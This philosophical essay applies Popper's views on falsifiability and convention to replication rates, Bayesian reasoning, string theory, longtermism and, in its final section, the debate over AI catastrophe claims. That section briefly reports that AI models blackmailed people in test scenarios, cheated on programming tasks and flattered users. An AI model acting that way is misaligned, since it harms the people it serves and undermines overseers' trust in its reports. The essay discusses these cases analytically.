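- In 47 per cent of cases, the original effect lay within the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with its data.
- When they combined each original study with its replication, 68 per cent of the combined results were significant. This measure assumes that the original results were unbiased.

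They also compared the size of the effects, which were on average half as large in the replications as in the originals.

An invented pair of studies shows how the measures can disagree. One team finds a correlation of 0.40 between two traits in 52 people, and another finds a correlation of 0.18 in 103 people. To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n people, statisticians convert it into

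z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3),

go 1.96 standard errors to either side, and convert the two ends back. The original interval runs from 0.14 to 0.61 and the replication's from −0.01 to 0.36.

The table gives each measure's result for this pair. It also gives the success rates in the 2015 project and in a larger one that Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

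| Measure of success | Invented pair | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Fails (p = 0.07) | 36% | 49% |
| The original effect lies in the replication's interval | Fails | 47% | 29% |
| The replication's effect lies in the original's interval | Succeeds | Not reported | 39% |
| The two studies combined are significant | Succeeds (r = 0.26) | 68% | 75% |
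| The researchers judge that it succeeded | Depends on them | 39% | 51% |

Nobody has made a mistake in this example. The measures test different things, such as whether the second study would be convincing alone, or whether the two studies together show any effect.

The 2026 project covered 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in fields from economics to education. The replicators used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review their plans in advance. Their median sample was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent depending on the measure. The rate also depended on whether papers or claims were counted. By statistical significance, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated if each paper counts equally, but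 55.1 per cent of the claims did.

The two projects sampled different fields and years, so a difference between them does not show that research has improved or got worse. Which project in the table had the higher success rate also depends on the measure. The later one did better when success meant a significant result, and worse when it meant that the original effect lay in the replication's interval. Sample size may explain part of this, because a larger replication detects small effects more easily, but its narrower interval is also more likely to exclude the original estimate.

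The researchers' own judgements in the 2026 project did not provide an independent check, since they agreed almost perfectly with statistical significance (a correlation of 0.98). This supports Laudan's decision to stop relying on the intuitions of scientifically educated people, who seem to have learned to count a result as a success when it passes the usual test.

The same difficulty arises in related research. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 67 teams tried to reproduce the published results of 64 recent articles from the same data. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent of the articles when they started from the original authors' final datasets, but only 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026),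 at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies, because researchers can often justify several ways of analysing the same data.

The rates also don't show whether there is a problem. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the 2026 project, points out that nobody can call a replication rate low without a target. Tyner and colleagues agree that the best rate is unknown and suggest that it may depend on the purpose. Researchers who explore unlikely ideas should expect many failures, while a government basing a policy on a finding will want more certainty.

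A naturalist can answer that researchers can test the measures too. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested them with a numerical study designed to resemble the 2026 data and found that, at typical sample sizes, they cannot reliably show whether a single replication succeeded. He also re-estimated the effects in the real data by combining each original study with its replication and correcting for possible bias in the original. These methods rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2 to 81.3 per cent of the pairs. So the choice of measure isn't arbitrary, because testing can show that a measure doesn't suit the data.

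But such a test also needs an aim. A psychologist who wants to know whether an effect exists has a reason to combine the studies, while a doctor working out a dose needs the size of the effect and should care more about the intervals. Laudan is right that once they have said what they want to know, they can find out which measure serves them best, and then which rules of research lead to more successes on that measure, but Popper is right that they first had to decide what to count as a success. The danger he described arises when somebody reports that "half of all findings replicate" as a plain fact about science and leaves out that decision.

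## What Popper advises for claims that cannot be refuted

A person who dismisses a claim as "unfalsifiable" may also be overlooking that Popper's criterion rests on a decision. Whether a claim rules out any possible observation is a matter of logic, but Popper proposed using the answer only to separate empirical science from everything else. Someone who concludes that an unfalsifiable claim must be false or meaningless goes beyond his proposal and repeats the mistake he found in the verifiability criterion, by treating the result of a definition as a discovery about the claim.

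Unfalsifiable claims cannot all be false. No observation could refute "Somewhere there is a swan that is not white" or "Somewhere there is a swan that is not black", but if both were false, every swan would be both white and black. Nor can all unfalsifiable claims be true. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper gives the example of determinism, the theory that the present state of the world fixes its whole future. He thought that no observation could refute either determinism or its denial, yet one of them must be false.

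In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper says scientists can use his criterion to recognize theories that they will have to examine by means other than testing. If they find no other means, they may dismiss such a theory, though at some risk. For example, Galileo and many other rationalists rejected the idea that the Moon causes the tides because it sounded like astrology, but Newton later had to accept it.

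### Claims that are hard to test

Claims can be hard to test for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One kind is the claim that something exists at some unspecified place and time. Popper's example is the claim that some Latin formula cures every disease if pronounced correctly. Nobody can try every formula in every pronunciation, so no failure refutes the claim. Popper still thought it reasonable to believe that no such formula exists, because everything we know about diseases counts against it.

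Such a claim becomes testable when somebody adds enough detail to guide a search. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper describes how attempts to find the chemical element with atomic number 72 failed until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Bohr expected it to resemble zirconium, and in 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy reported finding it in zirconium ore and named it hafnium. If careful searches of such ores had found nothing, that would have counted against Bohr's theory.

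Claims about probabilities, such as that a coin is fair, become testable when people collect enough cases and decide in advance how far the results may differ from the prediction before they reject the claim. Suppose a physicist says that a radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. She would learn almost nothing from watching one atom, but about 37 billion atoms decay every second in a gram of radium, so she can check the figure very precisely.

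A claim about a single future event, such as "There will be a great earthquake in Tokyo", is an existence claim if it has no date. Once it has a date, we can test it by waiting. If a forecaster says only that there is a 30 per cent chance, neither outcome refutes her forecast. But we can check a long series of her forecasts, since about 30 per cent of the events to which she gave a 30 per cent chance should have happened. When nothing similar has happened before, we can test only the more general claims from which she worked out the figure.

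Other claims are testable in principle but not yet in practice. In the 1930s Schlick discussed the claim that there are high mountains on the far side of the Moon, which nobody could then observe. The claim was already empirical by Popper's criterion, because a possible observation could contradict it. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side in 1959. Until scientists have the right instrument, they can make such a claim more testable by finding another consequence that they can already observe.

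The logical form of a claim does not always show whether it can be refuted, however. "All human actions are selfish" looks as easy to refute as "All swans are white", but its supporters can find a hidden selfish motive behind any kind act. Popper suggested asking anyone who presents a theory as empirical to say under what conditions he would give it up. A believer in universal selfishness might name an anonymous gift that brings the giver no benefit. If he can't name any such condition, the problem is how he uses the claim.

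### Predictions and prophecies

In a lecture on the social sciences, Popper distinguished scientific predictions from "unconditional historical prophecies". Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody punishes offenders effectively. If she also finds that these conditions hold in a certain country, she can predict a black market there. Her reasoning has the form

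C → E, C, therefore E,

where C stands for the conditions and E for the event. If no black market appears, she knows that she was wrong about the rule or about the country, and she can look into both.

Popper criticized historicism, his name for the belief that history has a plot and that people who discover it can foresee the future. He thought Marxists were historicists who hoped to predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses. But astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated by empty space and its motions repeat. Societies keep changing, partly because people make new scientific discoveries. Popper thought social scientists should instead trace the unintended effects of what people do. For example, a man who wants to buy a house in a certain district does not want prices there to rise, but he helps to raise them by looking for one.

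Popper's conditions for long-range prediction are probably too strict. A country's population is neither isolated nor stationary, yet demographers can estimate how many seventy-year-olds it will have in fifty years, because most of those people already live there. Their estimate is conditional on death rates and migration not changing much. If it turns out badly wrong, they can find out which assumption failed. A prophecy made without conditions can't be corrected in this way, because it has no stated assumptions to check.

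### Questions for an irrefutable theory

Some theories cannot be refuted, however carefully people state them. Popper's main example is Kant's determinism. Kant held that if we knew enough about a person's mind, body and surroundings, we could predict what he would do as reliably as an eclipse. In other words, his future actions follow from some true description of him together with the laws of nature. If a psychologist predicts wrongly, Kant can always answer that she did not know enough.

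Popper considered asking Kant to supply the description so that other people could test it. He rejected this request because it assumes that nobody can rationally discuss an untestable theory. He suggested treating the theory as an answer to a problem, and asking:

- Does it solve the problem, or merely shift it?
- Does it solve the problem better than other theories?
- Is it simple, and does it lead to anything new?
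- Does it contradict other theories that we need for other problems?

Kant believed in determinism because he thought it followed from Newton's theory, which he took to be certainly true. He also believed that people are free when they make moral choices, and he never reconciled the two beliefs to his own satisfaction. Determinism does badly on Popper's questions here because it solves one of Kant's problems by creating another. Popper then asked whether determinism follows from Newton's theory. He thought Kant would have given it up if shown a clear proof that it does not, even though no observation had refuted it.

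The philosopher of science John Norton offered an argument of this kind in 2003. He imagined a small mass resting on top of a dome, shaped so that the acceleration of the mass depends on its distance r from the top:

d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution of this equation is that the mass stays at the top for ever. But for any time T there is another solution, in which it stays there until T and then slides down according to

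r = (t − T)⁴ / 144.

Newton's laws allow both, so they do not determine whether or when the mass will start to slide. Critics reply that the laws do not properly apply at the tip of the dome, where the curvature is infinite.

If Norton is right, Kant loses his reason for believing in determinism, but determinism may still be true. Quantum mechanics does not settle the matter, because in 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a deterministic version that makes the same predictions as the usual one. Popper was convinced that determinism was false, but applying his questions here shows only that Kant had no good reason to believe it.

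Critics can fairly call the questions vague, because Popper does not say how to weigh the answers. A determinist may say that determinism is simple, and fruitful because it encourages people to keep looking for causes, which Popper himself recommended as a rule of method. Someone who cares more about moral responsibility may reject determinism, and no formula will show which of them is right. This would not have troubled Popper, who thought that nobody ever solves a philosophical problem for good. But the questions help people find out what they disagree about, and some of those disagreements, such as whether determinism follows from Newton's laws, are precise enough to argue about.

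### Atoms and natural selection

Popper called an untestable theory a "metaphysical research programme" if it guides scientists by suggesting which problems to work on and what a good solution would look like. His best example is atomism. Greek philosophers proposed in the fifth century BC that the world consists of atoms and empty space. Nobody could refute this, because its defenders could always say that atoms were too small to see. According to Popper, this excuse stopped working once scientists committed themselves to an estimate of the size of molecules.

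In 1905 Einstein showed how to test the idea by watching tiny particles in water. If molecules were hitting a particle from all sides, it would drift from its starting point by an average distance that grows with the square root of the time. Using the estimates then available, he calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across would move about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. The French physicist Jean Perrin and his students measured such movements a few years later and confirmed the theory. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had long doubted that atoms existed, changed his mind.

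It would have been a mistake to call atomism meaningless, but we remember it because it succeeded. To judge how often untestable ideas are worth pursuing, we would also have to count the failures. Popper mentions one, the belief in a philosopher's stone that turns base metals into gold. He thought few metaphysical ideas had influenced science more, though nobody believes it now.

Natural selection is a more disputed example. Popper called it a metaphysical research programme in his 1974 autobiography. Dolbeault (2024) explains in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* that Popper considered it testable that species have evolved, but doubted whether anyone could test the claim that natural selection explains how they evolved. If we found only three species of bacteria on Mars, a Darwinian could say that no other forms had been well enough adapted to survive. And if "well adapted"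 means "able to survive", the statement that the well adapted survive is a tautology, true because of the meaning of its words. But Popper also thought the theory had been very useful, for example in leading biologists to study how bacteria become resistant to penicillin.

He soon changed his mind, at least in part. According to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010), he gave the first Darwin Lecture in 1977, and its text appeared in the journal *Dialectica* the following year. Brian Harper, an engineer at Ohio State University, posted passages from it online in *Popper Recants* (1999). In them, Popper says that he has changed his mind about the "testability and logical status" of natural selection, and that several leading Darwinians, including Fisher, had misled him by describing it as if it were a tautology. He still thought that severe tests were hard to find and that the theory worked well as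 a research programme.

Dolbeault thinks that Popper changed his mind less than people usually suppose. In 1978 Popper pointed out that natural selection is testable if it is defined narrowly, so that it excludes sexual selection, in which animals evolve features that attract mates. But it then fails as a complete explanation of evolution. If it includes sexual selection, it is as hard to test as before. Dolbeault's account of the argument seems fair, but the change still matters. By Popper's own criterion, a theory with known exceptions is empirical, so he could no longer call natural selection almost a tautology.

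The British philosopher Michael Ruse had already replied to the Mars example in 1977. He argued that if Martian life were old, genetically varied and spread across several separate environments, biologists would be worried to find that no new species had formed. Dolbeault objects that Ruse gives no figures for any of these conditions, so a Darwinian could always say there had been too little time or variation.

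In a laboratory, however, biologists can supply the figures. They can grow two strains of bacteria separately, measure how fast each multiplies, and predict what will happen when they mix the strains. If one strain's growth rate is higher by 0.1 per hour and both have plenty of food, its numbers relative to the other's should grow a hundredfold in about 46 hours. The prediction is not a tautology, because the biologists measured the growth rates before the strains competed. But the experiment tests natural selection in only one flask and gives little evidence about the history of life, which was Popper's main concern.

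### Degrees of belief

Popper's questions may help someone to discuss an uncertain claim, but they do not tell her how likely it is to be true. She might need to know this to decide whether to buy earthquake insurance or pay for another search. Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, think that we should hold beliefs to various degrees and revise them by the rule

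P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, the probability we gave it before seeing the evidence e, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e) is its overall probability.

The search for Vulcan, the planet that astronomers once believed to be disturbing Mercury's orbit, shows how the rule works. Suppose that each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding Vulcan if it exists, and that the searches succeed or fail independently. Someone who thought at first that it was as likely as not to exist should lower the probability after one failed search to

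(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

The table shows where people with different priors end up.

| Prior probability that Vulcan exists | After three failed searches | After six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 37% | 3.6% |

No search refutes the claim, but everybody comes to doubt it. The rule also explains why claims like the one about the Latin formula are so hard to test. If the formula exists, any one attempt has only a tiny chance of finding it, so a failed attempt hardly lowers the probability that it exists. Bayesians thus treat testability as a matter of degree and give some weight even to inconclusive evidence.

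But Bayesians have to adopt conventions too. The evidence does not determine where the three people in the table start, and they still disagree after three searches. The assumption that searches fail independently is another choice, since a planet too faint for any telescope would escape them all. Bayesians can at least state these choices openly, and a reader who dislikes a prior can put in another and calculate again. It is harder to allow for explanations nobody has thought of. To calculate P(e), we have to consider every way the evidence could have come about. An astronomer in 1860 could compare an unseen planet with errors in the observations or a small change to Newton's law, but she could not include general relativity. She might have given Vulcan a high probability because the rivals she knew of were weak.

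Bayesian updating also doesn't help with Kant's determinism. If every possible observation is equally probable whether or not determinism is true, P(e | h) equals P(e), and a Bayesian's degree of belief in determinism stays at its starting value. To choose that value sensibly, she will need something like Popper's questions.

Popper replied to probabilists in general that every universal law has a probability of zero in a large enough universe. Suppose that any given swan has a 99 per cent chance of being white, independently of the others. Then the chance that 1,000 swans are all white is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the number of swans grows. A Bayesian need not assume independence, however. She can give the law a prior probability of 1 per cent and spread the remaining 99 per cent evenly over all the possible proportions of white swans. After 1,000 white swans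 and no others, the probability of the law is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1001) ≈ 0.91.

If a Bayesian starts with a prior of exactly zero, her probability stays at zero whatever evidence she sees. Popper's reply therefore depends on a choice of prior, and he cannot use it to show that the Bayesian's choice is wrong.

Popper also argued that scientists do not want the most probable theories, because the more a theory rules out, the less likely it is to be true. This is a good reason not to judge theories by probability alone. But a Bayesian can agree that scientists should look for bold theories and still want to know how far to rely on one after testing it. Popper would say only how well the theory had stood up to tests so far, which he called its degree of corroboration and insisted was not a probability.

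In 1983 Popper and David Miller published a more direct argument in the journal *Nature*. Suppose that somebody rolls a die and tells us that the number is even. The probability that it is a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the hypothesis "it is a six" into two parts. One is "it is a six or it is even", which follows from what we have just learned. The other is "if it is even, it is a six", which they took to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. The probability of this second part falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In general it changes by

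−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)),

which is never positive. They concluded that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. In this example, the news that the number is even excludes one, three and five, but gives no reason to prefer six to two or four.

The calculation is correct, but critics such as the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that the second part is what goes beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller's conclusion would also not help someone who had bet on the six. Her chance of winning has doubled, so she has good reason to ask a higher price if somebody offers to buy the bet.

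## Three present disputes over hard-to-test claims

A bet on a die ends when somebody looks at the die. In the three disputes below, nobody expects a decisive observation soon, and people disagree about how far they may rely on a claim in the meantime. The troubles with the verifiability criterion and the 5 per cent level suggest putting the same four questions to each dispute:

- What exactly does each side claim?
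- Which conventions does the reasoning rest on?
- Does either side present a convention as a fact?
- What have people agreed in advance to count against the claim?

### String theory and the multiverse

String theorists hope to combine quantum mechanics and gravity by proposing that particles are tiny vibrating strings, not points. The mathematics requires ten dimensions of space and time, so six must be curled up too small to detect. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, reports that there are at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl them up, each of which would produce a universe with different properties. Many cosmologists think that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, and that this expansion may still be creating new regions elsewhere. Together, these ideas suggest a multiverse, in which distant regions that we can never observe have different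 laws and constants.

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014) objected to colleagues who, they thought, wanted to excuse such theories from testing. They cited Popper for the rule that "a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific", and wanted proponents to say what evidence would make them abandon the theory, which is what Popper asked of people who call all actions selfish. They also suggested that journals move speculative work to other categories, such as mathematical cosmology.

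The physicist Sean Carroll thinks this runs several kinds of untestability together. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguishes five levels:

| Could a test refute the theory? | Carroll's example |
|---|---|
| No conceivable test could | Freud's theory, as Popper saw it |
| We can imagine a test but could never do it | Looking at regions beyond our cosmic horizon |
| The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical | Building a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy |
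| Tests can reach only some versions | Dark energy that changes extremely slowly |
| Yes, with a test we can do | General relativity, if large masses did not bend light |

Carroll draws the important line below the first row, because the theories in the other four might be true. Popper's criterion puts it in roughly the same place, since it requires only that a theory contradict a possible report. Ellis and Silk draw it much further down, so they need a stricter rule than the one they borrow from Popper. They point out, for example, that Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices was elegant and wrong, and that pseudoscientists might claim the same exemption as string theorists. These are good arguments for adopting a strict rule as a convention, but Ellis and Silk present the rule as a settled fact about science.

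Carroll makes the opposite mistake when he says that falsifiability "was never the way that scientific theories were judged". This may be true, but it describes what scientists have done, and Popper was proposing what they should do. Carroll also says that it would be unscientific to reject the multiverse because of "an invented methodological principle". In Popper's view, people invented all such principles, including Carroll's own, so this alone is no objection. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) is closer to Popper on this point. It treats falsifiability as a rule that scientists may revise, and questions whether the rule should be accepted for ever as the correct definition of science. It also argues that the multiverse is not a theory but a consequence of theories that people can test. Physicists reason in the same way about the inside of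 a black hole, from which nobody could send back a report.

Carroll's main example is the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space. If it were large and positive, galaxies could never have formed. In 1987 the American physicist Steven Weinberg argued that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers should expect to find a value that is not zero and not far below the limits known at the time. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small positive constant would explain. The percentages in this table are invented, but they follow Carroll's reasoning:

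| Explanation | Belief before 1998 | Chance of a small, measurable constant | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some mechanism makes it exactly zero | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| Some mechanism makes it small but not zero | 20% | 0.1 | 29% |
| It is small by luck | 2% | 0.5 | 14% |
| It varies across a multiverse | 8% | 0.5 | 57% |

A physicist who starts with 1 per cent for the multiverse, and gives the other 7 to the first explanation, ends up at about 14 per cent. Both physicists have moved towards the multiverse without observing another region of it. But Ellis and Silk object that supporters of the multiverse could have given the same explanation whatever astronomers had found, which puts the 0.5 in the last row in doubt. Calculating that figure requires a rule for how common each value is among infinitely many regions. Physicists call the choice of rule the measure problem, and the several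 rules they have proposed give different answers. Carroll admits that it is hard to see how anyone could test such a rule, and that a century from now his degree of belief might still lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Trusting a theory before testing it

The philosopher Richard Dawid defends string theorists' confidence in another way. In Dawid (2017), *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, he gives three arguments that can raise the probability of an untested theory:

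- Scientists have looked hard for alternatives and have not found any.
- Similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests in the end.
- The theory turned out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain.

In string theory, for instance, physicists derived a known formula for the entropy of a black hole by counting the ways its parts could be arranged. Dawid thinks each argument supports the same hypothesis, that few theories can fit the data. If so, the one scientists have found is more likely to be right. He admits that each argument is weak alone. Physicists may have found no alternative because they have not been clever enough, but this is less plausible if theories they trusted for the same reason later passed their tests. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats the requirement that at least two of the arguments must apply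 together.

Ellis and Silk attacked the idea that "elegance will suffice". Dawid rejects it too, because nobody has tested whether elegant theories tend to be right, so a scientist who relies on elegance has to accept the connection as a "dogmatic posit". He also says that arguments like his have never conclusively established a theory. The dispute is partly over the word "confirmation", which means any increase in probability to a Bayesian philosopher and something close to proof to most physicists.

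Dawid's second argument relies on a hidden convention about which earlier theories count as similar. Dawid mentions the Higgs mechanism, which most particle physicists trusted long before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. Ellis and Silk mention SU(5), a simple and beautiful unified theory from the 1970s that turned out to be wrong. The success rate depends on which theories are on the list, just as the survey of scientists depended on who counted as one. Dawid recognises the difficulty and doubts whether string theory, which is much harder to understand than its predecessors, belongs on the same list.

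The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), denies the premise that string theory has no alternatives. He regards Dawid's arguments as useful for a preliminary judgement but too weak to show that a theory is reliable, because people pile up such arguments for whatever they already believe. He adds that some experimental results should lower a Bayesian's confidence in string theory. The obvious example is the absence of the partner particles that many string theorists hoped to see at the Large Hadron Collider. Ellis and Silk point out that theorists can always say the particles are too heavy for the collider to produce. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) raises the concern that Dawid's air of objectivity will help string theorists justify their dominance in the field.

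### String theory in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to find out which assumptions lead to string theory. In an August 2025 paper described by Wolchover, Cliff Cheung and three colleagues assumed that collisions between fundamental objects become very gentle at extreme energies, along with one more technical condition, and found that only the formulas for colliding strings fit. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and long-standing critic of string theory, called this "sophistry", since physicists already knew that strings have this property. In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two colleagues started from an ordinary theory of point particles. They assumed the highest possible degree of supersymmetry, a symmetry relating particles of different spin, and again arrived at a string formula, though only in an approximation that leaves out rarer processes. We do not observe this much supersymmetry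 in nature.

Cheung invites critics to attack his premises: "If you want to break our conclusion, break the assumptions". This is how Popper wanted people to treat conventions, and some physicists have challenged the assumptions. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach, points out that both papers assume particles can collide against a flat background, and that space-time may be nothing like flat at such tiny distances. Cheung's co-author Grant Remmen replies that any complete theory should still describe what happens in flat space. The results clarify the disagreement, but they show only that strings follow if the assumptions hold, and no experiment has yet tested the assumptions at those energies.

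Other physicists have looked for something that would count against string theory. Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, start from the fact that the weak nuclear force groups particles into families. The electron and its neutrino, for example, form a family of two. No known string model that reproduces the familiar particles contains a family of five or more. Discovering such a family without any other new particles would therefore rule out every known string model. A charged member of a family of n would typically last long enough for light to travel

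44 / (n² − 1) centimetres,

or about 1.8 centimetres for a family of five, so it could leave a track that stops partway through the detector. From existing searches for such tracks, Baumgart and colleagues conclude that a family of five must be heavier than about 675 GeV, or some 700 times the mass of a proton. If these particles made up dark matter, they would probably weigh about 14,000 GeV, well beyond the collider's reach.

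This is the nearest thing in the debate to an answer to Ellis and Silk's question. But Baumgart and colleagues have only conjectured, from the models people have built, that string theory forbids such a family. If experimenters found one, string theorists could look for a new model that contains it, and nobody has agreed in advance how long they may look. The "swampland" conjectures, about what no theory of quantum gravity can allow, are also unproven. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) suggests that people might use them to debunk string theory, but a physicist could also give up the conjecture and keep the theory. *Landscapes at Colliders* (2025) describes particles that experimenters might find if one kind of multiverse exists, but their absence would not count against the other kinds.

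In August 2026 King's College London announced in a press release, *String theory finally testable with power of AI*, that scientists had "robustly proved" string theory to be testable. The study behind it, *Bayesian inference on Calabi–Yau moduli spaces and the axiverse* (2025), is more modest. Jain, Sheridan and colleagues examined what physicists would learn about the shape of string theory's curled-up dimensions if they detected an axion, a hypothetical light particle that may make up dark matter. They found that a relatively heavy axion would fit only some of the shapes.

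Such a detection would exclude particular string models, which would be an advance. But the calculation assumes that one of the shapes is right, so excluding some of them only makes the others more probable. To test string theory itself, physicists would need a possible result that fits none of the shapes. Jain and colleagues also had to decide how probable each shape and size was before any detection. They chose a rule taken from the geometry of the problem, partly because it favours no particular size, and set aside the unsolved question of what fixes the size. They state these choices and their reasons, but the press release mentions none of them.

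### Forecasts about the far future

Strong longtermism is the ethical view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's choices. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended it in a working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They say that when we compare actions, we can often begin by ignoring effects in the next 100 or even 1,000 years, and use short-term effects mainly to break ties.

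Their argument combines a forecast with a rule for making decisions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least

0.01 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people = 10¹⁵,

or a quadrillion. Next, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a world government within a century. Suppose also that a billion dollars of grants would improve the average life under it by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. A donor who gives $10,000, or one hundred-thousandth of the billion, can then expect to do as much good as saving

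10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 10¹⁵ = 100 lives.

The same sum given to a malaria charity would save about three.

The decision rule rests on several conventions, including choosing the action with the highest expected value, however small the chance of success, and counting well-being equally whenever it occurs. If we instead valued each year's well-being 1 per cent less than the previous year's, everything more than 1,000 years away would make up less than one part in 20,000 of the total for a steady population. Greaves and MacAskill state the assumption of equal weighting openly. They call it fairly uncontroversial and say they know of no moral philosophers who reject it, but the number of philosophers who accept a moral rule cannot justify it.

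Two followers of Popper, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, criticised the argument for strong longtermism in 2020. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg objects that nothing constrains the numbers. If one person gives a project a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and another gives it 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, Chugg sees no way to decide between them. A defender who accepts the tiny chance can still justify the project by assuming more future people. With the 10⁶⁴ future beings that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated, even that chance is worth 10⁴³ lives. Chugg contrasts this with estimates for malaria charities, which researchers base on trials and can correct.

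The result of the world government calculation depends heavily on such figures. If the future held 30 trillion people instead of a quadrillion, the donor would do about as much good by giving to the malaria charity.

Masrani argues that these expected values are undefined, not just uncertain, because there are infinitely many possible futures. In an endless row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. Rearranging the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one makes two-thirds seem to be black. Since the order is arbitrary, Masrani concludes that "the probability of a black ball" has no meaning here, and neither does the probability of a good future.

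This shows that counting does not work, but people can assign probabilities to an infinite list in other ways. They can give the possibilities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to exactly 1, but they then have to defend their choice of weights. So Masrani has found a missing convention and presented it as an impossibility. One reader of Chugg's post asked whether the argument would also prevent us from calculating expectations about next year, which also has infinitely many possible versions.

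Masrani's other argument, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, is that Popper proved in 1957 that nobody can predict humanity's future. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict today what we shall only know tomorrow, so we cannot predict the course of history. He added that this does not rule out conditional predictions, such as the one about a black market. The proof therefore counts strongly against claims to know what people will be doing in a million years. It counts less against the claim that if a pandemic kills everybody, there will be no later generations, because that claim requires no knowledge of future discoveries.

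Other readers defended the numbers. One replied to Chugg that a figure can be very uncertain without being arbitrary, because people can argue about it. For example, if nobody could ever settle beyond the Earth, the highest population estimates would have to come down. Chugg answered that no law of physics forbids such settlement. The same reader compared forecasts about humanity with astronomers' predictions about the death of the Sun, which are scientific although it will take billions of years to check them. The comparison is only partly apt, because astronomers can test their theory now on millions of other stars. Another reader said that Greaves and MacAskill's sums begin with "suppose" and only illustrate a point. They do introduce the sums that way, but their practical conclusion needs numbers that somebody believes. *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*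 (2020) accepts the warning against utopian thinking but rejects the objection to expected values.

Chugg also presents a disputed choice as settled. He writes that Bayesian epistemology "has been refuted", and a reader who agreed with some of his other points called this rash. If both sides dropped the Bayesian approach, they would still have to choose another way of acting under uncertainty.

One figure in the argument, how long deliberate changes last, can be partly tested. Political scientists have found that national constitutions last about 19 years on average. If an improvement to a world government lasted that long, it would affect about 2 billion lives, and the donor's $10,000 would do as much good as saving one-fifth of a life. A longtermist can answer that the argument depends on the rare change that lasts almost for ever. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend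 entirely on the 0.1 per cent chance of permanence, and history contains no case from which to estimate that chance. Neither side has said what evidence about how long institutions last would change its mind.

### Claims that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if companies use anything like present methods to build AI systems far more capable than people, those systems will have goals that nobody intended and will kill everyone while pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems and only explains results afterwards. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the continued development that Yudkowsky and Soares want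 to stop.

The claim is technically falsifiable, because one such system that left people alone would refute it. But anyone who runs this test accepts the risk that the claim is true. It is more useful to ask what the claim implies for weaker systems, and here the two sides interpret the same evidence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users, and say that "alien drives" would produce this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is all too human. Nobody had defined "alien" beforehand, so the list cannot settle the dispute.

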